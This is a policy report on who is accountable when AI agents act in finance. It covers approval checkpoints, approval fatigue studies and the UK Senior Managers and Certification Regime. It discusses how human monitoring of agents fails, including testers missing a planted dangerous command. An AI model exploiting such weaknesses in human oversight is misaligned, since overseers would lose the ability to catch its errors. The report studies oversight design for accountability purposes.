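# Holding senior managers accountable for AI agents instead of the staff who approve their actions

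## Why the person who approves an agent's action tends to get the blame

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can take actions, such as making payments or changing records, as well as produce text. Organisations often add an approval checkpoint, where a proposed action waits until a frontline employee, the reviewer, approves or rejects it. When an approved action does harm, the reviewer's name is next to it in the log, so the reviewer is easy to blame. A different approach is to hold a senior executive accountable for the agent and everything around it, including the checkpoint.

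Experts have not settled on one definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. It advises organisations to require human approval before high-stakes actions or irreversible ones, such as payments.

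### Two reviewers and 100,000 refunds

Suppose a bank's agent proposes 100,000 refunds a year and two reviewers approve or reject them. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, each must handle about 227 refunds per working day. A seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks, meetings or other duties leaves just under two minutes per refund. In that time the reviewer has to read the customer's complaint, find the transaction, check whether the bank has already paid, and decide whether the agent applied the refund policy correctly.

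The reviewers can only approve or reject the agent's actions. They did not choose the model or set the agent's permissions, such as the largest refund it can propose and the accounts it can read. Managers decided that two people were enough and set the daily targets, and a product team decided what information appears on the screen. IMDA divides the work similarly, with leaders defining what agents may do and which data they may reach, product teams handling design and testing, and users attending training, following the usage policy and reporting bugs.

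Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call an arrangement like this "trivial monitoring", meaning that the human can let the machine proceed or stop it but cannot otherwise affect what it does. The term is technical, and they accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. They group the failures of such arrangements into five types: those of the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside pressures such as unsuitable workplace requirements. Only one of the five concerns the human, and that one includes fatigue and overload, which on the refund desk depend heavily on staffing and targets.

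### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system. Elish, an anthropologist, was writing after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but drew the idea mainly from older accidents.

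The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a partial meltdown in 1979 after a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed primarily human error in a headline. The presidential commission that investigated described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

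Elish describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between control and responsibility. In aviation, where the mismatch is particularly clear, software has taken over more and more of the flying, but US rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification widens the gap because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though research has long found that people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the autopilot gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed on paper.

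The same logic applies to the refund desk. If the bank describes its agent as a tool that only proposes refunds, every wrong payment is by definition a reviewer's mistake. People then have no reason to lose trust in the agent or the people who bought it, or to question the business case for using it. The bank retrains or replaces a reviewer but doesn't change the two-minute allowance. Tesla proposed a similar design in 2015, in which a driver would "sign off" on the car's automated lane changes by clicking the turn signal.

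Elish gives an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its maker. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A reviewer is easier to blame than those technicians because the bad refund was on the screen, and anyone looking back can argue that the reviewer should have seen it. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

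### How often reviewers catch errors

Blaming the reviewer would be fairer if reviewers could usually catch the errors. Governments have tended to assume that they can. Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green found that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies allow accountability to shift from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to the frontline staff who operate it. There was also contrary evidence, including a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works,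 and win public approval for both.

That survey predates the spread of AI agents, but the policies have not changed much since. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in US rules for public-sector AI.

The evidence on reviewers has grown, and most of it is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer on the refund desk would reach the fiftieth refund in the first hour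 and forty minutes of the day.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces the requests, so it had a commercial reason to make human approval look bad. The testers were also working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people guarding real money might look harder. But the planted command was meant to be obvious, whereas a wrong refund usually looks like a right one. The company's data on ordinary users may be more relevant to the refund desk. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the whole plans an agent presents for approval. Plans may need changing more often, but the gap still suggests that people scrutinise a rare, substantial question more than a constant stream of small ones, and managers and designers decide which kind a reviewer gets.

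Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents falls almost entirely to users, who mostly lack the means to do it. To judge a step properly, an approver would have to know the task as an expert does, follow the agent's plan across many steps and foresee the action's possible effects. Companies that build agents admit part of the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions.

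The time a reviewer has also matters. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times don't apply directly to refunds, because the longer one includes repairing the code and a refund is simpler to check than a program. But even when participants missed the defect, they spent about three times as long as a refund reviewer gets.

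A visible failure did sharpen attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds, noticing one error would do little to help staff catch the next at a desk where most refunds are correct and errors are far apart.

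In the study closest to a bank setting, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals followed the advice just as often whether or not the developers had programmed the system to be fair. In interviews, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The researchers recommended relying less on individual overseers and more on a wider system of technical and organisational measures.

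Giving approvers a better interface may not be enough. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Changing who is accountable for the outcome may help more. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

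A reviewer who has ample time but approves refunds without opening them deserves criticism. Blame becomes unfair when it exceeds the control the person had, and some well-meant audits could make that more likely. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping and fast responses a sign of fatigue. Both are worth measuring, but managers staffed the refund desk to allow two minutes per response, so an auditor who marked that speed against the reviewer would be blaming them for a management decision.

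### Explanation, blame and legal punishment

Arguments about accountability often run together explaining what happened, blaming someone for it, and punishing someone in law.

Air accident investigators deliberately separate explaining an accident from assigning blame for it. AAIB's *Commercial Air Transport Leaflet 2019* (2019) says the job of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is to find the circumstances and causes of accidents to prevent more of them, and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the international rules make the same distinction. An investigator can therefore write that a pilot's action contributed to a crash without accusing the pilot of anything.

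Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong, and managers, colleagues, customers and journalists can all make it without a hearing. A reviewer can lose a bonus or a job as a result. Legal punishment requires a court or a regulator, a broken rule, and proof. Elish wrote about cultural blame and left legal liability aside, but warned that public perceptions of fault can influence formal proceedings through press coverage and official accident reports.

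On the refund desk, the cause of a loss, the person blamed for it and the party punished could easily all be different. Say the agent pays 400 customers twice because the screen does not show earlier refunds. An investigator would attribute the loss to the design of the screen and the lack of an automatic check for duplicates. The reviewer whose login is on the 400 approvals might get the blame. A regulator might fine the bank and take no action against any individual.

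### The named owner

The proposed alternative is a named owner, the senior person whose written responsibilities include a given agent deployment. At the bank this might be the head of retail operations, who can hire a third reviewer, lower the agent's refund limit, have the screen rebuilt or switch the agent off. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) in UK finance is an existing model, making named individuals answerable for defined areas of a firm. Some companies do something similar by choice. In IMDA's published case study of PwC Singapore's agent system for drafting internal reports, a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for ensuring suitable human oversight. Staff still review and approve what the agents write, so a named owner does not replace reviewers.

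Supporters of named ownership can argue that naming a senior owner takes unfair blame off reviewers, because anyone asking who was responsible finds a person who had real control over the arrangement. This could fail if people blame the owner and still blame the reviewer, or if a nervous owner collects more signatures from staff as protection. Supporters can also argue that liability makes the owner more careful. An executive who could lose money or a career has a reason to pay for testing and staffing, but also a reason to pay for paperwork that will look good afterwards.

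Either claim could be true without the other. A bank might hire a third reviewer because its head of operations fears a fine, and still dismiss whoever approved the 400 duplicates.

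## How the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime works

Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Clearing houses and stock exchanges remain outside it. A 2023 law would allow the government to bring them in, but HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) rules that out for now.

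### Why Parliament created it

The UK government rescued several large banks in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2012 regulators found that traders at Barclays had tried to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in loans and derivatives around the world, and other banks soon faced similar findings. The banks paid large fines, but few of the people who had run them faced any penalty. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards to examine what had gone wrong. In its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, the commission concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making.

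Both excuses were hard to answer under the old rules. Regulators vetted people before they took senior jobs but did not tie them to clear responsibilities afterwards. An executive who had never seen the traders' messages could truthfully deny knowing about them, and a member of a committee could say that the committee had decided. The same could happen at the bank with the refund agent. If the heads of operations, technology and risk approved the agent together, the head of operations could say that technology had tested it, the head of technology could say that risk had reviewed it, and the head of risk could say that operations was running it.

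The commission proposed deciding who was responsible for what before anything went wrong. Parliament adopted much of its plan in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which added the new regime to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the main statute on financial regulation.

### Functions, responsibilities and records

The regulators designate certain top jobs, including chief executive, finance director and chief risk officer, as senior management functions. Before appointing someone to one of these jobs, a firm must check that the person is honest, competent and financially sound, and then get a regulator's approval. The statutory deadline for a decision is three months. The FCA met this deadline in 99.7% of cases in the latest quarter, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). The PRA reports in its *Review of the Senior Managers and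 Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that its median decision time fell from 62 days to 28 in a year.

Some functions depend on what a person does rather than on their job title. The "other overall responsibility" function, for example, covers executives who run part of the business without holding another designated job. The FCA expects the holder to be the most senior person reporting to the governing body, so the head of retail operations at the bank might be too junior. If that person reports to a chief operating officer who reports to the board, the chief operating officer is more likely to be the senior manager. The person named as owner in a bank's AI policy may therefore not be the senior manager in law.

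Firms must also divide a list of "prescribed responsibilities" among their senior managers. These include countering financial crime and protecting clients' money. Each should go to the most senior person who manages that area, and the FCA has published guidance on when two people can share a responsibility.

Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which the firm files with the regulator. Banks and some other firms must also keep a responsibilities map showing how they are governed and who is responsible for what. *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* says the FCA will consider both documents when it works out how far a senior manager's responsibilities extended. At the bank, the chief operating officer would find it harder to argue that the technology department owned the agent if the officer's statement covered "retail payments, including automated refunds" than if it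 covered only "operations".

Responsibilities can also get lost when people change jobs. In *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, the FCA says a departing manager should prepare comprehensive handover notes covering any ongoing matter the successor would reasonably expect to know about. It also expects senior managers to arrange suitable cover for temporary vacancies. If a departing chief operating officer's notes recorded customer complaints about the refund agent, the successor could not later claim to be unaware of them.

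### The Conduct Rules and certification

The Conduct Rules are standards of behaviour that apply to all employees of a regulated firm except ancillary staff, such as receptionists and cleaners. They require staff to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly, observe proper standards of market conduct and, in retail business, act to deliver good outcomes.

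Four further rules apply to senior managers. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* sets out the other two rules, which are to delegate to suitable people and oversee them effectively, and to disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive.

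The certification part of the regime covers people below senior manager level whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, such as mortgage advisers, some traders and managers of significant business units. Their firm, rather than the regulators, must assess them and certify each year that they are fit and proper. The FCA counts about 139,000 people performing 261,000 certified functions, according to EconoTimes. The head of retail operations could well be one of them. A refund reviewer probably would not be, although the Conduct Rules would still apply.

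Many firms consider annual certification a poor use of time. In HM Treasury's consultation, several respondents described the certificate as a formality, and firms with many certified staff complained of carrying out thousands of assessments. A small minority defended certification, saying it reinforced individual accountability below senior management.

### The duty of responsibility

The duty of responsibility is set out in Part V of the Act (*Performance of Regulated Activities*, 2017). A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible at the time for the activities in which the breach occurred, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it. The regulator has to prove all three conditions.

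The duty cannot apply unless the firm has committed some breach, however careless the manager was, so a financial loss alone is not enough. If the agent pays 400 customers twice, the bank loses money but might not have broken any rule that protects customers. If the agent wrongly turns down 400 valid claims, the bank may have failed to handle complaints fairly. Either error could also reveal a breach of the requirement to maintain adequate systems and controls.

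To decide whether the activity was in the manager's area, the FCA starts with the Statement of Responsibilities and the map, but also considers how the firm worked in practice. A chief operating officer who set the reviewers' targets every month would struggle to avoid responsibility by arguing that the documents were vague.

Whether the manager took reasonable steps is usually the hardest question. The duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones, so a manager who inherits a problem has to deal with it. The manager has to do what a competent person would have done in that job at that time, but does not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The FCA has said it will not judge with hindsight.

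Neither regulator provides a checklist that guarantees safety. Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps* describes the term as deliberately flexible, because what is reasonable depends on the firm, the manager's responsibilities and the problem. The FCA's guidance lists relevant considerations, including:

- whether the manager took reasonable care over the available information and reached a reasonable conclusion
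- what the manager knew, or should have known, about regulatory concerns
- whether the manager dealt with suspected problems promptly
- whether reporting lines were clear
- whether the manager understood the business, including any unusually profitable part of it.

The PRA's guidance is similar but adds examples of steps a manager might take, such as reviewing the area on arrival, questioning management reports, getting expert advice and making sure the area has enough resources. The PRA also considers how long the person had been in the job and how much time they had to act. A chief operating officer two weeks into the role would have a stronger case than one who had received monthly reports on the refund desk for two years.

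Several of these considerations involve things a reviewer cannot control. The regulator could ask why the bank had only two reviewers, whether anyone had tested how many errors they caught at two minutes per refund, and what the senior manager did after learning that the reviewers approved almost everything. A human approval step would be some evidence of care, but the manager would still have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on it.

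### How regulators judge delegation

The regime allows senior managers to delegate work, since no executive can check 100,000 refunds, but they remain responsible for what they delegate. Regulators look first at whether it was reasonable to delegate the task, then at whether the manager chose someone suitable and supervised that person properly.

Under the FCA's guidance, the manager should have reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate has the competence, knowledge, skill and time to deal with the matter. Its example of an unreasonable delegation is giving a complex problem to a compliance department with only enough staff for routine work, without first making sure that it had the capacity. Similarly, choosing two capable, well-trained reviewers for the refund desk might still be unreasonable if they had too little time to do the job.

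The manager must then ask for reports and question what they say. If the desk reports a 99.8% approval rate every month, the agent might be very accurate, or the reviewers might have stopped reading. A senior manager who never tried to find out which was true would be in a weak position. A manager who commissioned a check of 500 approved refunds, found few errors and kept monitoring would have a good defence even if a serious error later got through. The FCA's guidance accepts that a manager can exercise reasonable judgement and still be wrong.

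### The dropped reversal of the burden of proof

Parliament originally enacted a tougher duty. Under the 2013 Act, if the regulator showed that the firm had broken a requirement in a senior manager's area, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The parliamentary commission had recommended this reversal of the usual burden of proof.

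The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversal of the burden of proof, and the change took effect in May 2016. Section 25 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 added failure to take reasonable steps to the definition of misconduct. The regulator now had to prove that failure, whereas managers had previously had to prove as a defence that they had taken reasonable steps.

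Supporters of the reversal argued that the executive could provide the evidence more easily than the regulator. A senior manager knows which reports they read, which warnings they received and what they did in response, while an investigator has to reconstruct this years later from emails and minutes. The commission had also seen that regulators rarely managed to build cases against top bankers under the ordinary burden of proof. Critics of the Treasury's decision said it was giving in to the banks and weakening the part of the regime that executives feared most.

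Opponents of the reversal said it treated people as guilty until they proved their innocence, which might breach their right to a fair hearing. They also expected it to deter good candidates from senior jobs and encourage those who took them to collect paperwork. The government planned to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate for them. The new duty would instead apply to all firms under the regime. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

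Bailey was right about what senior managers have to do, since the standard of reasonable steps stayed the same. But the burden of proof matters when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody at the bank can find any record of why it hired only two reviewers. Under the original law, the chief operating officer might have lost the case because of this. Under the present law, the missing record may count against the officer, but the regulator still has to show that the decision was unreasonable.

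The regulator has to show that misconduct is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A manager who disputes the FCA's decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence afresh.

### Penalties and the criminal offence

If a senior manager commits misconduct, the regulators can fine or publicly censure them, suspend their approval, or restrict what they may do. The regulators can also withdraw approval from someone who is no longer fit and proper, or ban that person from some or all regulated financial jobs. A ban could cost a mid-career executive far more than a fine.

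The Act sets no maximum fine. In most cases against individuals, the FCA starts with a share of what the person earned from the job during the breach, ranging from 0% for the least serious cases to 40% for the most serious. It then adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors, deterrence and any settlement. Firms may not pay an employee's FCA fine or use insurance to cover it.

The regulator can act against the firm, the individual or both. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* describes action against senior managers and other individuals as one of the regulator's main tools for deterring breaches. It also says that punishing the firm for an individual's actions may be inappropriate if the firm took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

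The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence, separate from the duty of responsibility, for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank, building society or major investment firm to fail. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager took or agreed to the decision, or failed to take steps they could have taken to prevent it. They must also prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the institution to fail, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The offence would apply to a faulty refund agent only if the losses caused the bank to fail, so regulatory penalties matter more in almost every foreseeable case involving an AI agent.

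### Junior staff remain liable

Junior staff can still be liable under the regime. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an employee can be guilty of misconduct by breaking a Conduct Rule or by being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach. A refund reviewer who approved claims without opening them could break the rule on due skill, care and diligence. The senior manager might also be guilty for ignoring the problem, but the manager's responsibility would not give the reviewer a defence.

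The FCA's guidance gives reviewers some protection, because it says a person breaks a Conduct Rule only if they are personally at fault, either by acting deliberately or by falling below a reasonable standard in all the circumstances. A reviewer who made an honest mistake in the two minutes available should have a good defence. The FCA also does not need to find a junior employee at fault before acting against a senior manager, so it could conclude that the reviewers did their best in a badly designed job and still act against the manager.

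In practice, the bank that employs the reviewer usually decides first whether they have broken a Conduct Rule and what discipline to impose. The managers who make that decision may include the people who set the reviewer's targets. If the bank issues a formal written warning, suspends or dismisses the reviewer, or cuts their pay because of a breach, it generally has to tell the regulator. The finding may also appear in a reference if the reviewer later applies for a certified or senior job.

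The reasonable steps test could give a senior manager a reason to blame a reviewer. A chief operating officer might argue that they had appointed a competent person, provided training and a clear policy, and could not have foreseen that the reviewer would ignore the policy. That would be a legitimate defence if true, but it would also suit a manager trying to draw attention away from the two-minute allowance. The regime gives investigators a reason to look at whoever designed the reviewer's job, but it does not require the employer to treat the reviewer more leniently.

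### The 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. On 22 April 2026 the Treasury published its plans for legislation, and the FCA and PRA published changes they could make under their existing powers. Most of the regulators' changes took effect on 24 April. Some changes to the FCA's certification rules and firm-size thresholds followed on 10 July, as did new guidance on 1 September connected with its policy on bullying, harassment and similar misconduct.

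| Part of the regime | Changed during 2026 | Needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | A firm filling a temporary or unexpected vacancy has 12 weeks to apply for approval, instead of 12 weeks to obtain it. The Senior Manager Conduct Rules apply to the stand-in. | Firms could notify the regulators of some appointments instead of seeking approval first. |
| Statements of Responsibilities | Firms have up to six months to report changes and need submit only the latest version. | Parliament would repeal the detailed statutory requirements, leaving the regulators to set their own. |
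| Certification | Firms can issue certificates by email and use annual appraisals for the assessment. The FCA removed overlapping certifications, about 15% of roles. | Parliament would remove certification from the Act, including the annual renewal. |
| Conduct Rules | The FCA clarified which breaches firms must report. | Parliament would repeal the statutory duties to report breaches and train staff. The regulators would keep the power to make Conduct Rules. |
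| Duty of responsibility | No change to the test. | No change to the test proposed. |

None of the April documents changed the duty of responsibility. HM Treasury's list of planned legislation does not include it. The FCA amended five parts of its rulebook, but not the part with its guidance on the duty. When respondents worried that the Senior Manager Conduct Rules would be too harsh on temporary stand-ins, the PRA pointed to its existing guidance on reasonable steps.

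The change to Statements of Responsibilities could still affect how the duty works. If the bank launches its refund agent in May and gives responsibility for it to a different executive in June, the regulator might not receive the new statement until December. The bank has to keep a full record of the changes, so investigators could establish who was responsible in between, but they would rely more on the bank's own files.

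Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) records that the government introduced its bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page shows that it had reached the House of Commons by the end of November. On 22 October, before the bill had passed, the regulators began consulting on how to use it, proposing to replace the certification regime and allow notification for some senior roles. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) says the number of roles requiring enhanced checks would fall significantly.

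EconoTimes reports that the FCA estimates the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million. Firms would still have to check that staff were competent and suitable. For most staff below senior manager level, firms would have to report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal. A firm could still give a refund reviewer an ordinary written warning, but would no longer have to report it to the regulator.

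Executives whose appointments the firm only notified to the regulators would still be subject to the duty of responsibility and the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. But the regulators would have less chance to stop an unsuitable person from taking the job, a risk that lawyers warned of in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and it cites the duty of responsibility as one of the safeguards. If the bill passes, the FCA expects to finalise its rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force later that year. The regime would then rely more than it does now on holding executives to account after they start.

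## How UK financial regulators apply the regime to AI agents

The FCA and PRA have not written separate accountability rules for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, both regulators consider that the SMCR and existing rules on outsourcing, model risk and operational resilience already cover AI. A bank that launches a refund agent therefore has to work out which of its existing senior managers is accountable for it.

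### Which senior managers answer for an agent

At least four senior managers could be accountable for some part of an agent. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus at many firms to be on the holder of the Chief Operations function (SMF24), because that person normally runs the firm's technology. The holder of the Chief Risk function (SMF4) normally manages the firm's risk controls. An executive who runs a business line, such as insurance claims or complaints, remains accountable for how the firm treats customers there, even if an agent does most of the work.

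The fourth is whoever is responsible for model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused by staff. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework for managing model risk. That framework includes keeping an inventory of models and having someone independent validate them. The bank can choose the manager, and the chief risk officer is an obvious candidate. The departments that use each model remain responsible for how they use it.

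Suppose the refund desk and the technology department both report to the bank's chief operating officer. If the agent wrongly refuses hundreds of valid claims, the FCA is most likely to investigate that officer. But the chief risk officer might have to explain why nobody noticed the refusals, and the person responsible for model risk might have to explain why the agent went live without validation. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming colleagues in technology or risk. The regulator would still have to prove its case against each person separately.

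### Why there is no senior manager for AI

The regulators consulted firms on creating a senior management function just for AI. Respondents to the October 2022 discussion paper thought existing governance and the SMCR were sufficient, according to the Bank of England's summary of responses, *FS2/23*. The regulators agreed, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. They kept to that position when the House of Commons Treasury Committee later took evidence on AI in finance. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP.

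A dedicated function would have some advantages. One person would see every agent in the firm and could notice, for example, that ten departments depended on the same supplier's model. That person might also know more about the technology than a typical chief operating officer. Making one person accountable would also make it harder for executives to blame one another, one of the problems that led Parliament to create the regime. Addleshaw Goddard accepts that dividing responsibilities between several business areas can be complicated.

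The main objection is that an executive responsible for AI would not run the refund desk. They could not hire a third reviewer or lower the daily target without the chief operating officer's agreement, so they would be accountable for someone else's decisions. That could create a moral crumple zone at senior level. The chief operating officer, in turn, could treat the agent as someone else's responsibility. FD Capital points out that under the present arrangement no executive can dismiss AI as another person's job.

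The function would also be hard to define. As firms use AI for more of their work, an executive responsible for all AI use would be responsible for much of the firm. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the FCA has argued that the existing regime gives firms an incentive to collect data on the effects of AI. That incentive is most useful when it applies to an executive who can act on the data.

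For the refund agent, the case against a dedicated function is stronger, because most of the important decisions concern staffing, limits and workflow. A better argument for one is that someone needs to see all the firm's agents. A bank could meet that need by having the chief risk officer keep a list of every agent and supplier, while each business executive stays accountable for the agents in their own area.

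### The Treasury Committee's call for guidance

On 20 January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the committee recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the main AI and cloud providers brought into the Critical Third Parties regime, which gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. It also asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who is accountable when AI causes harm, and what level of assurance senior managers must have. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as intended and that its controls are effective.

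The committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque AI tools, particularly the risk of harm to consumers. It also appears to have heard that uncertainty about personal liability was putting firms off using AI in some areas.

Past enforcement cases about the launch and migration of IT systems give senior managers some guidance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers from them that senior managers must already consider what a new AI tool is for, understand what it depends on, have it tested, take care over approving it and check how well it performs.

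The same law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, gives an example that would still be hard to judge. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody could fully prevent this. The tool cuts the average time to handle a customer's case from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally at fault, but considers the point arguable under the present rules.

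The answer probably depends on how soon the manager found out. At a bank handling 100,000 refunds a year, a 5% failure rate would mean about 96 bad outcomes in the first week and 5,000 in the first year. A manager whose checks revealed the problem within a week, and who then stopped the tool, would have a much better defence than one who learned of it a year later from complaints. It would also matter whether the pilot was big enough to reveal the problem, since even 100 cases should have produced about five failures.

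### The Mills Review's five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), usually called the Mills Review, came out in July and drew on 140 written submissions. Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels according to what the human does. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

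| Level | Human role | On the refund desk | What Mills found about the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A reviewer asks an AI tool to summarise a complaint. | It works effectively. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The reviewer and the AI work through a claim together. | It works effectively. |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI recommends a refund and the reviewer decides. | It works effectively, but people may need to challenge the AI's output. |
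| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares the payment and the reviewer authorises it. | Accountability remains clear, but overseeing the process gets harder. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays refunds within set limits and staff monitor the results. | Accountability remains clear but is harder to exercise, and firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control. |

At level 4 the senior manager is still accountable, but has to show that staff can properly oversee work they no longer do themselves. At level 5 nobody decides individual cases. Mills warns of a possible gap in which an AI-driven decision causes harm but the regulator cannot identify anyone who was responsible for it in practice. The gap is more likely if the model is hard to inspect or its performance drifts. It might narrow if newer kinds of model prove easier to explain, or if better testing tools help senior managers take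 reasonable steps.

The refund desk is at level 4 on paper, but its two reviewers spend less than two minutes on each refund and approve almost everything, so in practice it is closer to level 5. Mills recognises that reviewers may provide weak oversight if they are overloaded, lack information or trust the model too readily. To satisfy Mills, a firm that keeps a person "in the loop" would also have to be clear about what that person must do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they escalate a problem.

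The levels could also give senior managers a bad incentive. Suppose the bank let the agent pay the smallest 70% of refunds automatically and sent only the other 30,000 to the two reviewers. Each reviewer would then have about six and a half minutes per refund instead of two, enough to check some of them properly. But the automatic refunds would move from level 4 to level 5, where a senior manager would find it hardest to show control. A cautious chief operating officer might keep human approval on every refund because it looks safer, which would leave the reviewers exposed to blame for errors they had no time to find.

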